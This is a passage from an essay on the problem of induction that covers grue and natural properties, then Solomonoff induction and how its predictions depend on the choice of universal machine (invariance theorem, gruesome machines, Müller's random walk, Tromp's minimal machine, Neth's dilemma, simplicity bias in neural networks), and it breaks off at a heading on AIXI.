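The most popular answer is that some properties really are special. David Lewis called such properties natural and thought naturalness comes in degrees. In *Naturalness*, Dorr and Hawthorne illustrate his view with the property of being negatively charged, which is much more natural than being either negatively charged or part of a spoon. If green is more natural than grue, perhaps that is why green emeralds support the prediction that the next one will be green.

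Titelbaum accepts that natural properties may exist, but asks how we could find out which ones they are. Our observations don't entail a list of them, so we would have to decide which list the evidence favors. But if evidence favors hypotheses only relative to such a list, we can't use evidence to choose the list without already having one. An 18th-century chemist who wondered whether "phlogiston" or "oxygen" named a real kind of thing could not have settled the matter by assuming the answer, or by relying on the older word, "phlogiston", which turned out not to name anything real.

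Titelbaum argues that we can't escape the circle by adjusting our list and our judgments about evidence until they agree. If people who start with different lists reach different results, then what the evidence favors depends on the starting list. If everyone reaches the same result, including someone who started with "grue" wherever others had "green", then the process of adjustment must itself be biased toward certain properties.

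An externalist could say that we don't need to know the list, because the evidence favors whatever the true list implies, even if nobody can tell what that is. Titelbaum finds this hard to reconcile with the history of science. The followers of Copernicus were wrong about some basic categories of astronomy, yet they could tell that the evidence had come to favor their theory. He also imagines a chemist whose evidence is neutral between phlogiston and oxygen. On the externalist view, if oxygen is a natural kind, she is justified in predicting that an imaginary experiment will turn out as the oxygen theory implies. After imagining enough experiments, she could conclude from the theory's many correct predictions that it is true, without having done any of the experiments. Titelbaum admits that committed externalists have answers to similar objections and probably won't change their minds.

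He prefers to give up the idea that evidence favors hypotheses independently of who is considering it. Each person also brings something to the evidence, such as a language, a scientific tradition or a prior. Given a prior, the rules of probability still determine what the evidence favors, so people can still reason badly. But two people with the same evidence can reasonably reach different conclusions. This view fits the theorem better than the alternatives do, but it is very permissive. Avni (2024), in *Indistinguishability as a constraint on priors*, points out that someone with a strange enough prior could see many green emeralds and rationally conclude that all emeralds are grue.

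To rule this out, we would need to know which properties are special before we have any evidence, and Titelbaum doubts that we can. A complicated definition is not enough reason to reject "grue", since "bilaterally symmetrical" also has a complicated definition and is useful. Our sense of which things belong together has also been wrong before. "Odorless" may once have seemed a natural category, but the substances that people can smell turned out to have almost nothing else in common.

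Later writers have been more optimistic. Hedden (2015), in *A defense of objectivism about evidential support*, bases evidential support on how well hypotheses explain the evidence. Bradley (2020), in *Naturalness as a Constraint on Priors*, replies that explanation relies on natural properties, and proposes giving higher priors to more natural hypotheses. He agrees with Titelbaum that evidence can't reveal which properties are natural, but thinks reason can. If we had physics textbooks that each described a different possible world, we could work out each world's basic properties from its textbook, and learning which world was ours wouldn't help. Lewis had also denied that naturalness varies from world to world, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Natural Properties*.

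Bradley's proposal avoids an awkward consequence of Carnap's late work, which tied the admissible concepts to the senses. If you gained the ability to see infrared light, Carnap's approach would require you to change your priors, although it is hard to see why a change in your eyes should affect what you expect before you have any evidence. But Bradley concedes that his method doesn't determine how to divide probability between worlds with entirely different basic properties, such as a Newtonian world and a quantum one. This is a serious limitation, because scientists most need help choosing a vocabulary when they don't yet know what the basic properties are.

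Avni tries to do without natural properties. He numbers a person's experiences in order, repeating a number whenever an experience is indistinguishable from an earlier one. Someone who sees only green emeralds gets 0, 0, 0 and so on, while someone who sees twenty green emeralds and then blue ones gets twenty 0s followed by 1s. Avni gives simpler patterns higher priors. The numbers are the same whether we call the emeralds green or grue, so the choice of words doesn't affect the priors. But the patterns still depend on what a particular person can tell apart. Someone who can't distinguish green from blue would get all 0s in both cases.

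Avni's method, like Bradley's, needs a measure of simplicity. Avni considers using the length of the shortest computer program that prints the pattern, but acknowledges that this length depends on the programming language. If a language has a built-in command for printing twenty 0s and then 1s, the pattern for emeralds that change from green to blue can have a shorter program than the pattern for emeralds that stay green.

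## How much does the choice of universal machine matter to Solomonoff induction?

In 1964 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published a general theory of prediction based on program length. The theory represents the data as a string of symbols and assigns a weight to every program that could print the string, with shorter programs getting more weight. It therefore depends on the choice of universal machine, as does the measure of simplicity that Avni considered. But a simple theorem limits how much the machine can matter, and this is the usual reason for treating the choice as harmless.

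### From state descriptions to strings

In *Notes on Scientific Method*, Solomonoff called his approach "essentially that of Rudolf Carnap", with a more complex probability function. If we take Carnap's language with one predicate, B, put the individuals a, b, c and d in order, and write 1 for each that has B and 0 for each that doesn't, each of the 16 state descriptions becomes a string of four bits. The degree to which the evidence about a, b and c confirms that d has B is then the probability, given the first three bits, that the next is 1. Sterkenburg notes in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* that Solomonoff posed the problem in Carnap's notation and shared his view that we can make predictions without first formulating laws.

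The two probability functions differ in what they can learn. Carnap's c* depends on how many individuals have B, but not on their order. After 50 repetitions of 01, it gives a probability of 1/2 that the next bit is 0, as it would after any other arrangement of 50 zeros and 50 ones. Carnap meant to deal with order later, but only with laws under which each symbol depends on a fixed number of symbols just before it. Putnam thought this too narrow, because scientists could also discover, for example, that the 1s occupy exactly the prime-numbered positions. Carnap replied that no physicist would seriously consider such a law. Solomonoff's function can learn it, and any other pattern a computer could generate.

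In *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, Solomonoff (1964) presented four versions of his theory of induction, with few rigorous results, and discussed how much they depend on the choice of universal machine. Leonid Levin later made the theory precise.

### Short programs and probable strings

The machines in the modern theory read a stream of input bits and write a stream of output bits, which they can't erase. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x on a universal machine U is the length of the shortest program p that makes U print x:

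K_U(x) = min {length(p) : U(p) = x}.

A string of a million 1s has low complexity because a short program with a loop can print it. Most strings have no such short program. There are 2^n strings of n bits but fewer than 2^(n−10) programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one string in 1,000 has a program more than 10 bits shorter than the string.

To turn lengths into probabilities, suppose we choose U's input by tossing a fair coin for each bit. The Solomonoff prior M_U(x) is the probability that the output begins with x. The chance of tossing any particular program of length L is 2^(−L), so

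M_U(x) = Σ 2^(−length(p)),

where the sum includes every program p that makes U print x, with or without further output, and we count each program only up to the bit that completes x. A program that is one bit shorter is twice as likely to come up, which is how the theory favors simple explanations. To predict, we divide as Carnap did: after x, the probability that the next bit is 1 is M_U(x1)/M_U(x). (Some programs stop printing at some point, so the probabilities of 0 and 1 can add up to less than 1.) No algorithm can compute these numbers exactly, so anyone who wants to use them has to approximate.

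The prior solves one of Carnap's problems, which is that c* gives every general law a probability of 0 when there are infinitely many individuals. Here, "everything has B" means an endless string of 1s. If a 10-bit program prints that string, the law has a prior probability of at least 2^(−10), or 1/1,024, so M_U is at least 1/1,024 for a run of 1s of any length. Each further 1 multiplies M_U by the probability we had given that 1, so these probabilities must approach 1. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, proves the same for every computable sequence. The result holds on any universal machine, since each has some program that prints endless 1s. But that program may take 10 bits on one machine and 10,000 on another, which affects how soon we should trust the pattern.

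### The compiler argument

The invariance theorem holds because we can write an interpreter for any universal machine on any other. Let U and V be universal machines. Some string z, the interpreter for V, makes U behave exactly like V on whatever follows it, so U(zp) = V(p) for every program p. The length of z is the compiler constant, c.

Now take the shortest program for x on V. If we put z in front of it, U prints x as well, so

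K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c.

An interpreter of length c′ in the other direction gives K_V(x) ≤ K_U(x) + c′. The two complexities therefore never differ by more than the larger of c and c′, and neither constant depends on x. Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at this kind of complexity independently. According to *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026), Solomonoff already indicated in his first proposal that changing the machine has only a limited effect.

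Coin tossing gives us a similar result for predictions. With probability 2^(−c), the first c tosses happen to spell out z. In that case U goes on to behave like V, so its output begins with x with probability M_V(x). Hence

M_U(x) ≥ 2^(−c) × M_V(x).

If c is 100, the factor 2^(−c) is about 8 × 10^(−31), which hardly sounds reassuring. It looks better in terms of logarithmic loss, a standard way to score predictions. Someone who gave probability q to the bit that then occurred loses −log₂ q bits. This is nothing if q was 1, 1 bit if q was 1/2, and 10 bits if q was 1/1,024. The total loss on a string is the sum of these losses, which is −log₂ of the product of all the q's. With the Solomonoff prior, each q is M_U of the string including the new bit, divided by M_U of the string before it. Everything in the product cancels except M_U(x), so the total loss is −log₂ M_U(x), and the inequality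 becomes

total loss with U ≤ total loss with V + c.

So with c = 100, someone who uses U loses at most 100 bits more than someone who uses V on any string. Over a million predictions, the extra loss averages at most 0.0001 bits per prediction.

Over 50 predictions, however, it is 2 bits each. Blind guessing, which gives 0 and 1 a probability of 1/2 every time, loses only 1 bit per prediction, or 50 in all. Even if V predicted all 50 bits perfectly, the theorem would allow U to do worse than blind guessing, giving the correct bit a probability of only 1/4 each time. The theorem therefore provides no useful guarantee about U for a string this short.

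How soon the theorem becomes useful depends on c. Hutter counts 100 bits as a reasonable size for such a constant, and perhaps even 2^30 bits (about 134 megabytes), but not 2^500. The table gives the most that U can lose per prediction, on average, beyond what V loses:

| Bits predicted | c = 100 | c = 2^30 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | about 21 million |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | about 1.1 million |
| 1 million | 0.0001 | about 1,100 |
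| 1 trillion | 0.0000000001 | about 0.001 |

With the larger constant, even a million bits of data are far too few for the theorem to help.

Hutter also uses this kind of reasoning to claim an advantage over the principle of indifference. Suppose we give each hypothesis a weight of 2^(−K), where K is its complexity. We might describe a coin by its bias or by the square root of its bias, or group all non-black objects together or divide them into white and colored ones. A short program can convert one description into the other, so switching changes each weight by at most a constant factor. The same is true of lengths and areas in the cube factory, since squaring takes only a short program.

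This is an improvement on a uniform density, but it doesn't help much when there is little data. If the conversion takes 10 bits, a weight could change by a factor of 1,024, enough to turn a probability of 1/2 into 0.999. Hutter ignores such factors for most of his discussion, which is reasonable when there is plenty of data to outweigh them, but the person at the cube factory has no data.

### Learning a computable world

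The invariance theorem compares two machines with each other. If the data come from a process that a computer could simulate, we can also compare each machine's predictions with the truth.

The simplest case is a deterministic sequence, such as the binary digits of π. If the shortest program for the whole sequence has K bits, M_U never falls below 2^(−K), so the total loss never exceeds K bits. Each prediction that gives the correct bit a probability of 1/2 or less adds at least 1 bit to the loss, so there can be at most K such predictions. For a sequence with a 100-bit program, that means at most 100 bad predictions, however long we continue. Hutter's version of the bound takes 1 minus the probability given to the correct bit at each step and limits the sum to K ln 2, or about 69 for this sequence.

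If chance is involved, the best we can do is to match the true probabilities. Hutter measures how far off we are by the squared Hellinger distance,

(√q₀ − √t₀)² + (√q₁ − √t₁)²,

where q₀ and q₁ are our probabilities for 0 and 1, and t₀ and t₁ are the true ones. The expected sum of these distances over an endless sequence is again at most K ln 2, where K is now the complexity of the process. For a fair coin, giving heads 0.6 and tails 0.4 produces a distance of about 0.0101. If our machine needed 100 bits to describe a fair coin, we should therefore expect to be that far off at most about 6,800 times. Hutter also proves that no other reasonable prior can improve these bounds by more than a constant, where "reasonable" means that a short program can compute the prior.

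In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that if everything with a positive probability under the true process also has a positive probability under our prior, then with probability 1 our predictions approach the true probabilities as the data accumulate. The Solomonoff prior meets this condition for every computable process, because it gives each one some positive weight. So if the data come from a computable process, predictions made with U and with V will approach the same values with probability 1. The exceptions, such as a fair coin that lands heads forever, have a total probability of 0. The theorem doesn't establish how long the convergence will take.

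Sterkenburg describes a further guarantee that holds even if the world isn't computable. On any sequence, the total loss with the Solomonoff prior exceeds that of any given computable prediction method by at most a constant. The constant is −log₂ w, where w is the weight the prior gives to that method, so it depends on the universal machine.

### When a run of zeros should turn into ones

The compiler constant depends on both machines, so we can make any particular string as simple as we like by choosing the second machine to suit it. For example, given an ordinary universal machine U and a string x of a million coin tosses, we can build a machine V that prints x if its first input bit is 1. If the first bit is 0, V runs the rest of the input as U would. V is universal because it can run any program for U with one extra bit of input. But x has a complexity of 1 on V, and almost certainly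 close to a million on U. Sterkenburg notes that the difference in a given string's complexity between two machines can be "literally anything". So if Wei Dai's question about whether complexity is subjective concerns individual strings, their complexity seems to be as subjective as the choice of machine.

We can use the same trick to change a prediction. Suppose a 10-bit program on U prints zeros forever. This time, if the first input bit is 1, let V print a million zeros and then ones forever. If the first bit is 0, V runs U on the remaining bits, as before. After a million zeros, someone who uses U is nearly certain that the next bit is a zero. On V, the program that switches to ones has weight 1/2, while the program for endless zeros needs 11 bits and has weight 2^(−11). If we ignore all other programs, the probability that the next bit is a 1 is 1,024/1,025, or about 0.999.

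Philosophers call such a machine "gruesome", after "grue". The resemblance is close, because someone who had always used V could complain that the endless zeros are complicated, since they take 11 bits on V while the switch to ones takes only 1.

V is still an excellent machine by the standard of the invariance theorem. It needs only one bit to imitate U, so its total loss never exceeds U's by more than 1 bit. If the zeros continue forever, the total loss is about 10 bits with U and 11 with V. V does better at first, losing about 1 bit over the first million zeros, compared with about 10 for U. It then loses about 10 bits on a single prediction, after which the two machines agree exactly.

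The two machines can give opposite answers about what happens next even after a million observations, and even if the total loss is limited to 1 bit. An average loss of 0.0001 bits per prediction doesn't rule this out, because the loss need not be spread evenly. This matters to anyone who wants to know how strongly the evidence so far supports the next prediction, which is the question Carnap was trying to answer.

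*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), by Rathmanner and Hutter, accepts part of this, namely that for a short string and any finite continuation, we can find a machine on which that continuation is the one to expect. It maintains that the choice of machine is a problem only for short strings, but our example used a million bits and would work just as well with a billion. It also suggests putting prior knowledge, perhaps even all of science, in front of the data so that the string is always long. That would help against a machine chosen beforehand, but anyone who knows how we have encoded science can build a machine whose shortest program prints all of it and then continues with something absurd.

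The treatise is more defensible if we choose the machine first and keep it. V makes its strange prediction only once. A more elaborate machine could have many short programs that switch from zeros to ones at different times, but it would still have some program for endless zeros. If that program had 110 bits, the machine could give a true zero a probability of 1/2 or less at most 110 times, though we wouldn't know in advance when.

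V also has all the long-run guarantees of the previous section, so they give no reason to prefer U. Sterkenburg explains why so many machines share these guarantees. We can build a prior by taking a weighted average of all the computable hypotheses and some others that a computer can only approximate, using a computable rule that gives every hypothesis a positive weight. The priors built this way are exactly the Solomonoff priors of universal machines, so choosing a machine is just another way of choosing a prior.

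Even the connection with simplicity depends partly on how we describe the prior. We defined M_U by feeding the machine the tosses of a fair coin, which makes a program's weight depend only on its length. Sterkenburg points out that we could use a biased coin, or many other random sources, and the universal machines would still give the same collection of priors. But with a coin that usually lands heads, a long program mostly of heads could have more weight than a short one of tails. So we can describe the same prior as favoring short programs on one machine or another kind of program on a different machine.

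### Disagreement without end

Any two of Carnap's functions with a fixed λ approach the same predictions on every sequence, because the imaginary observations count for less as real ones accumulate. In *Universal Prediction*, Sterkenburg (2018) proves that Solomonoff's theory lacks this property. For every universal machine, there is a second machine and a sequence on which the two machines' predictions never converge. He also withdraws as careless a statement from his earlier paper that the invariance theorem makes any two Solomonoff priors equivalent in the limit.

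Two predictors can disagree forever even if the difference in their total loss never exceeds a fixed limit on any sequence, because gains and losses can cancel. Suppose you give an outcome a probability of 0.6 and I give it 0.5. If it occurs, your loss is about 0.26 bits less than mine, and if it doesn't, your loss is about 0.32 bits more. If we repeated these predictions forever and the outcome occurred about 55% of the time, we would go on disagreeing without either of us getting far ahead.

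The proof relies on a sequence that Hutter and Muchnik constructed in 2007. It passes every computable test of randomness, as the tosses of a fair coin almost surely would, yet on some universal machine the predictions for it don't converge. Such sequences have a probability of 0 if the data come from a computable process, so they are less worrying than the million zeros, but they matter to someone who wants a guarantee without assumptions about where the data come from. The treatise's claim that predictions become independent of the machine as a string gets longer is true almost surely for computable processes, but not for every sequence. For every sequence, we can say only that the average losses per bit on two machines approach each other, because the total losses differ by at most a fixed number of bits, which goes to 0 when divided by a growing number of predictions.

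### Turning the world into bits

After choosing a machine, we still have to write our observations as a string. A meteorologist could write 1 for a rainy day and 0 for a dry one, or she could write 1 when the weather changes from the previous day and 0 when it stays the same. If rainy and dry days alternate, the first code gives 0101… and the second gives a run of ones. A short program can convert either code into the other if we know the weather on the first day. We can treat this program as part of the machine, so changing the code has the same effect as changing the machine, and the total loss is limited in the same way.

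This is an advantage over c*. In Goodman's example where every third ball is red, the prediction from c* depended on whether we counted each toss or each run of three as an individual. With Solomonoff's prior, we can write one symbol per toss or one per run, and a short program will convert between them. On a machine where a short program repeats "non-red, non-red, red", we should expect the pattern to continue under either code.

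With emeralds, though, the choice of code can reverse the prediction, as the choice of predicate did for c*. Ten green emeralds give us ten 1s whether 1 stands for green or for grue, and on an ordinary machine we should then expect another 1. To convert one code into the other, a program only has to keep the first ten bits and flip the rest. So someone who uses the "grue" code on an ordinary machine makes the same predictions as someone who uses the "green" code on a gruesome machine.

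Some changes of code also lose information. If one meteorologist records only whether it rains and another also records the air pressure, no program can recover the second record from the first. The invariance theorem doesn't limit how much their forecasts can differ, because it compares two machines that receive the same data. We shouldn't want such a limit, since a drop in pressure is a good reason to expect rain.

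## Can the choice of machine be justified or made harmless in practice?

Most people would like to reject the gruesome machine as unnatural because it expects ones after a million zeros, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) calls the choice of machine a big, long-standing open question. Defenders of Solomonoff induction can keep looking for a definition or argue that they don't need one because predictions from different machines converge.

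### Müller's random walk

In 2010, Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* searched for a natural machine by comparing how easily machines can imitate each other. It began with an ordinary machine U and a machine V that has a string of a million coin tosses built in. If V's first input bit is 0, it prints the string. If the first bit is 1, it runs the rest of the input as U would. V can therefore imitate U with one extra bit, but U needs about a million extra bits to imitate V, because its program must contain the whole string. The example suggests that unnatural machines may always be hard to imitate.

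To make this precise, Müller imagined a random walk among universal machines. Once a machine has read an input bit, we can treat its behavior on the remaining input as a new machine. For example, when V reads a 1, it becomes U. We toss a coin to choose each bit and track which machine we reach. If one of the two bits would lead to a machine that isn't universal, the walk takes the other. If one machine can imitate another with a compiler of L bits, the walk has a probability of at least 2^(−L) of going from the first to the second in L steps.

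Suppose the walk involved only U and V, and moved from V to U with probability 1/2 and from U to V with probability 2^(−1,000,000). In the long run, it would spend only about 2^(−999,999) of its time at V. These long-run shares form the walk's stationary distribution. If the walk among all universal machines had one, we could average their Solomonoff priors, weighting each machine by its share, to get a single prior that didn't depend on anyone's choice of machine.

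Müller proved that no stationary distribution exists. He constructed an infinite series of machines, M₁, M₂, M₃, …, in which Mᵢ reads i bits. If all the bits are 0, Mᵢ turns into an ordinary universal machine. Otherwise, it turns into the next machine in the series. The probability of leaving the series is 1/2 at M₁, 1/4 at M₂ and 1/8 at M₃, so the probability of never leaving is 1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × …, or about 0.289. Every universal machine can imitate M₁, so a walk that starts at any machine may enter the series and never leave. As the walk continues, the probability that it is at any particular machine falls to 0, so there are no shares to use as weights.

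He also gave a proof from symmetry, which better explains what went wrong. Suppose we relabel the output of every machine by some reversible rule, such as swapping 0 and 1. The inputs stay the same, so if one machine can imitate another with a 50-bit compiler, its relabeled version can imitate the other's relabeled version with the same 50 bits. The walk depends only on how machines imitate each other, so a stationary distribution would have to give a machine and its relabeled version equal shares. A string and its relabeled version would then have equal probabilities. But we can relabel any string to get infinitely many others, and infinitely many equal probabilities can't add up to 1 or less unless they are all 0.

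One such rule converts the "green" code for emeralds into the "grue" code by keeping the first ten bits and flipping the rest. So even if the walk had had a stationary distribution, it could not have favored green over grue. We should expect this from Titelbaum's theorem, because Müller was trying to get predictions without treating any description as special.

Müller did find smaller sets of machines for which a stationary distribution exists. In one of them, any machine that reads a fixed reset string turns back into a particular universal machine. With a two-bit reset string, that machine's share of the stationary distribution is at least 1/4. But someone has to choose the string and the machine, and relabeling the outputs of any set that works gives another set that works equally well. Müller concluded that every attempt to remove the dependence on a machine must fail, because we can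 always rename the things that the strings describe. This seems too strong, since we might have a good reason to prefer one set of names, though that reason would have to come from something other than how machines simulate each other.

Müller has since found a way to accommodate the dependence. In *Realism about the external world*, McQueen and Müller (2026) debate Müller's theory that first-person states are more fundamental than the physical world. The theory uses Solomonoff's algorithmic probability for the chances of what an observer will experience next, and it counts only statements that hold for every universal machine. This avoids an arbitrary choice, but it leaves very little we can say about the next observation. On every machine, if zeros continue forever, the probability of another zero approaches 1. But we can't say that another zero is likely after a million zeros, because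 the gruesome machine is universal too. Across all universal machines, the probability for the next bit ranges from nearly 0 to nearly 1 however much data we have, whereas Walley's range for a red marble narrowed to between 0.39 and 0.41 after 100 draws.

### Short compilers

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* suggests a simpler test, under which a machine is natural if it has a short interpreter on an agreed reference machine. The test excludes the machine with a million coin tosses built in, because its interpreter would have to contain them all. The treatise dismisses such machines as a "philosophical nuisance", since nobody could build one without knowing the string beforehand.

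The gruesome machine is harder to exclude. "A million zeros and then ones" is easy to describe, so an interpreter for this machine might be only 50 bits longer than one for an ordinary machine. A limit strict enough to exclude it might also exclude many reasonable programming languages.

Short compilers also give only a weak guarantee about predictions. If two machines can imitate each other with 10-bit compilers, the probabilities they give to any string differ by a factor of at most 1,024. But a prediction is the ratio of two such probabilities, so under this bound the machines' predictions could differ by a factor of up to 1,024 × 1,024, or about a million.

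*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) considers requiring short compilers in both directions between the machine we are testing and a reference machine, but concludes that this "just pushes the choice" to the reference machine. If we use the gruesome machine as the reference, it passes the test because every machine can imitate itself without a compiler. An ordinary machine also passes, since the gruesome one can imitate it with a single extra bit.

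We can't avoid choosing a reference machine by looking for a large family of machines with short compilers for each other, as the programming languages in common use may have, because Müller's relabeling also works on families. If we flip every bit after the first million in every machine's output, we get a family of gruesome machines with exactly the same compilers between them.

The treatise admits that looking for the most natural reference machine is circular and that the problem "appears to be philosophically unsolvable". It argues that fixing some reference machine would do more good than trying to find the best one. A fixed machine would let researchers compare results and stop them from choosing a machine after seeing the data. But the treatise also calls the resulting prior "completely objective", which is hard to reconcile with choosing the machine by agreement. Agreeing on a machine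 gives us no evidence about whether emeralds will stay green, just as adopting an official list of color words gives us no evidence about what is in the closed box.

### A machine in 232 bits

If we must agree on a machine, a very small one seems a good choice because it has less room for hidden biases. John Tromp designed a language for this purpose in 2004, based on lambda calculus, a notation in which everything is a function. *Binary Lambda Calculus* encodes a function definition as 00, the application of one function to another as 01, and a reference to a function's input as a row of 1s followed by a 0. The function that returns its input unchanged is 0010. A complete universal machine takes 232 bits, or 29 bytes.

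This lets us replace some of the unknown constants with numbers. A 55-bit program prints 65,536 ones, which the file compressor gzip compresses to 344 bits. A 176-bit program prints Putnam's example, the sequence with 1s in exactly the prime-numbered positions. Someone who predicted this sequence with Tromp's machine would therefore give the correct bit a probability of 1/2 or less at most 176 times.

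Tromp also wrote an interpreter for Brainfuck, a tiny programming language with eight commands, in a version of his language that works with bytes. The interpreter is 829 bits long, which gives a compiler constant for two languages that people use, though rarely. Someone who predicts with Tromp's language will lose at most 829 bits more than someone who predicts with Brainfuck. This difference averages less than 0.01 bits per prediction after about 83,000 bits of data, or 10 kilobytes. That is small for a file but far more data than ten emeralds provide.

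But 829 bits is probably also enough for a gruesome machine. A universal machine for the byte version takes 355 bits, and judging by the 55-bit program, adding a long row of ones followed by zeros would take few extra bits. So a limit that allows Brainfuck would probably also allow a machine that predicts the ones will stop after a few tens of thousands.

It is also unclear why we should prefer the smallest machine. The 232-bit figure is the machine's length in Tromp's own language, and a gruesome language could reserve a one-bit code for its own universal machine. Even without such tricks, several designs are about equally simple. Tromp's *Binary Lambda Calculus and Combinatory Logic* (2006) presents compact interpreters for two languages. *Very Simple Chaitin Machines for Concrete AIT* objects that binary lambda calculus doesn't meet Chaitin's definition of a universal machine, and tries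 to construct simple machines that do. If a program's length differed by even a few bits between these languages, its weight would change considerably.

Small languages would be a good choice if the world's regularities tended to have short programs in them. This is plausible, since physicists can describe a great deal with a few short equations. But that evidence comes from experience, and it supports many small languages about equally.

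### Putnam's diagonal argument

According to the convergence argument, we don't have to choose the machine well, because predictions from any two machines will almost surely converge if the data come from a computable process. But these predictions are uncomputable, so anyone using the theory has to approximate them. Sterkenburg uses Putnam's 1963 argument against Carnap to explain what we lose by approximating.

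For any predictor that a computer can run, we can construct a computable sequence that defeats it, so no computable predictor can succeed on every computable sequence. At each step, we compute the probability that the predictor gives to a 1. If this is less than 1/2, the next bit is 1, and otherwise it is 0. The predictor never gives the correct bit a probability above 1/2, so it never does better than blind guessing. The sequence is computable because a program can run the predictor and apply this rule.

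With Carnap's c* and one predicate, we can construct such a sequence by hand. Before any observations, c* gives 1 a probability of 1/2, so the first bit is 0. It then gives 1 a probability of (0 + 1)/(1 + 2) = 1/3, so the second bit is 1. The next two probabilities are 1/2 and 2/5, so the next two bits are 0 and 1. If we continue, we get 010101…, an obvious pattern that c* can never learn. We could add a rule for spotting alternation, but the new predictor would also be computable, so another sequence would defeat it.

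Solomonoff induction can learn to predict every computable sequence only because it isn't computable itself. If a program could compute its predictions, we could use it to write a second program that prints an endless sequence of bits, each of which Solomonoff induction had given a probability of 1/2 or less. But if the second program is K bits long, Solomonoff induction can give the correct bit such a low probability at most K times, which is a contradiction.

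We can still approximate the predictions. To estimate M_U(x), we run more and more programs for longer and longer, and add up the weights of those that print x. This estimate can only rise toward the true value. But a prediction is one such number divided by another, so our estimate of it can go up or down, and we can't tell how close it is to the true value. When we approximate π as 3.14, by contrast, we know that the error is less than 0.002. Someone who needs a prediction by tomorrow has to stop the calculation at some point. As Sterkenburg points out, anyone who uses a computable rule to decide when to stop is using a computable predictor, so Putnam's argument applies.

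### Neth's dilemma

Sterkenburg also describes a dilemma that the philosopher Sven Neth posed in 2023. When critics object that the choice of machine is arbitrary, defenders of Solomonoff induction reply that the predictions converge. When critics object that nobody can compute the predictions, defenders reply that we can approximate them. But defenders can't combine the two replies, because the convergence theorems apply to the uncomputable priors, and two computable approximations don't have to converge with each other.

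Suppose Ann and Bob use different computable approximations, and let D be the sequence that Putnam's method produces from Ann's. Bob's approximation might include a 100-bit program for D with a weight of 2^(−100). If the data follow D, Ann will never give the correct bit a probability above 1/2, while Bob's probability for it will approach 1. After a million bits, Ann's total log loss will be at least a million bits and Bob's at most 100. Predictions from the uncomputable priors can also differ forever, but only on sequences that have a probability of 0 under every computable process. D is computable, so the predictions from both of those priors would converge to it.

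Ann and Bob could prevent this by agreeing beforehand on which sequences to rule out. But every computable predictor gives some computable sequence a probability of 0, so they would be assuming more than that the world is computable. People turned to Solomonoff induction partly to avoid such assumptions.

D is a contrived sequence, since it depends on Ann's predictions. An opponent in a guessing game who had a copy of her program could produce it, but it is unlikely to appear in weather data. Different approximations may well agree on most of the data that people care about. We would have to study particular approximations to find out, because the convergence theorems don't cover them.

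### The gold standard

Solomonoff wrote in 1997 that algorithmic probability could be "a kind of 'gold standard' for induction systems". On this view, the theory can guide us even if we never carry it out exactly. Sterkenburg quotes Grau-Moya, Hutter and colleagues, who wrote in *Learning universal predictors* (2024) that Solomonoff induction "arguably solved the century-old induction problem". Researchers usually approximate Solomonoff induction by limiting the computation, for instance by stopping each program after a fixed number of steps. If we keep raising the limits, we eventually recover the original theory.

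The best argument for treating the theory as an ideal is how much it guarantees on any machine, assuming only that the world is computable. The treatise gives a bound for decisions as well as predictions. Suppose each decision loses us between 0 and 1 points, and the decisions don't affect the data. If the process that generates the data has a complexity of K bits, the square root of our expected total loss is at most √(2K ln 2) more than the square root of the expected total loss for someone who knows the process. For K = 100, this is about 11.8. So if someone who knew the process would expect to lose a million points, we would expect to lose at most about 1,024,000, or 2.4% more.

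Sterkenburg replies that calling a method an approximation of this ideal means very little, because for any computable method we can find a universal machine and a set of limits that make it one. For example, blind guessing counts as an approximation to Solomonoff induction on a universal machine that copies its input to its output if the first bit is 1, and runs other programs only if the input begins with a thousand 0s. If we limit our search to inputs of fewer than a thousand bits, we find only the copying. Random input bits then come out as random output bits, so our prediction is always 1/2. Raising the limits would improve the approximation.

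So we could have described machine learning as moving toward the ideal no matter which methods researchers had developed. Sterkenburg also doubts that the ideal is much use as advice. It doesn't specify which machine to approximate, and every approximation researchers could run lacks the universal reliability that made the ideal attractive. He thinks the advice that remains is little more than to include as many hypotheses as possible.

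That advice would help with c*, which failed on 010101… because it included too few hypotheses. But it doesn't help anyone choose between an ordinary machine and a gruesome one, because both include every computable hypothesis.

### Simplicity in neural networks

Several recent papers connect Solomonoff induction with neural networks, which often do well on new data even when they are flexible enough to fit almost anything. Sterkenburg discusses an experiment in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard et al., 2025) on networks that compute Boolean functions. These functions give a yes-or-no answer for each combination of yes-or-no inputs. With seven inputs, for example, there are 128 combinations, so we can write each function as a string of 128 bits.

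Mingard and colleagues chose a network's parameters at random and recorded which function it computed. The probability of getting a function fell exponentially as its complexity increased. They measured complexity with Lempel-Ziv compression, which shortens a string by referring back to pieces that have already appeared. The result changed little when they chose the random parameters in different ways. They argued that such a bias toward simple functions would help explain why networks do well on new data, if real data are also simple, and they noted a "qualitative similarity" to Solomonoff induction.

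If every function were equally likely, a network's training examples would provide no evidence about the remaining cases, as with Carnap's c†. The experiment shows that these networks are strongly biased toward some functions from the start, which makes learning possible.

But Lempel-Ziv compression doesn't determine which universal machine to use. It finds repeated pieces and misses many other patterns, such as the one in the binary digits of π, which a short program can print. Mingard and colleagues used it as a substitute for the Kolmogorov complexity of 128-bit strings, but the Kolmogorov complexity of strings that short depends heavily on the machine. Tromp's Brainfuck interpreter takes 829 bits, more than six times the length of such a string. They also report that other measures of complexity give similar results, which makes the bias less likely to be an artifact of one compression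 method but also means that the results don't favor any one measure. Researchers who apply the theory to language models still have to choose a machine. *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (2024), for instance, defines the Solomonoff prior using a particular "reference universal Turing machine".

Sterkenburg recommends asking what kinds of data a network's bias suits. If networks with a certain bias keep doing well on photographs or text, we have good evidence for using that bias on more photographs or text. We could then choose a universal machine that reproduces it. Scientists in a mature field justify their vocabulary in the same way, and this may be the best justification available for a machine. But it relies on what we have already learned about the world, so we can't use it to choose our first machine, before we have learned anything.

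## Why does the choice of machine do more damage to AIXI?

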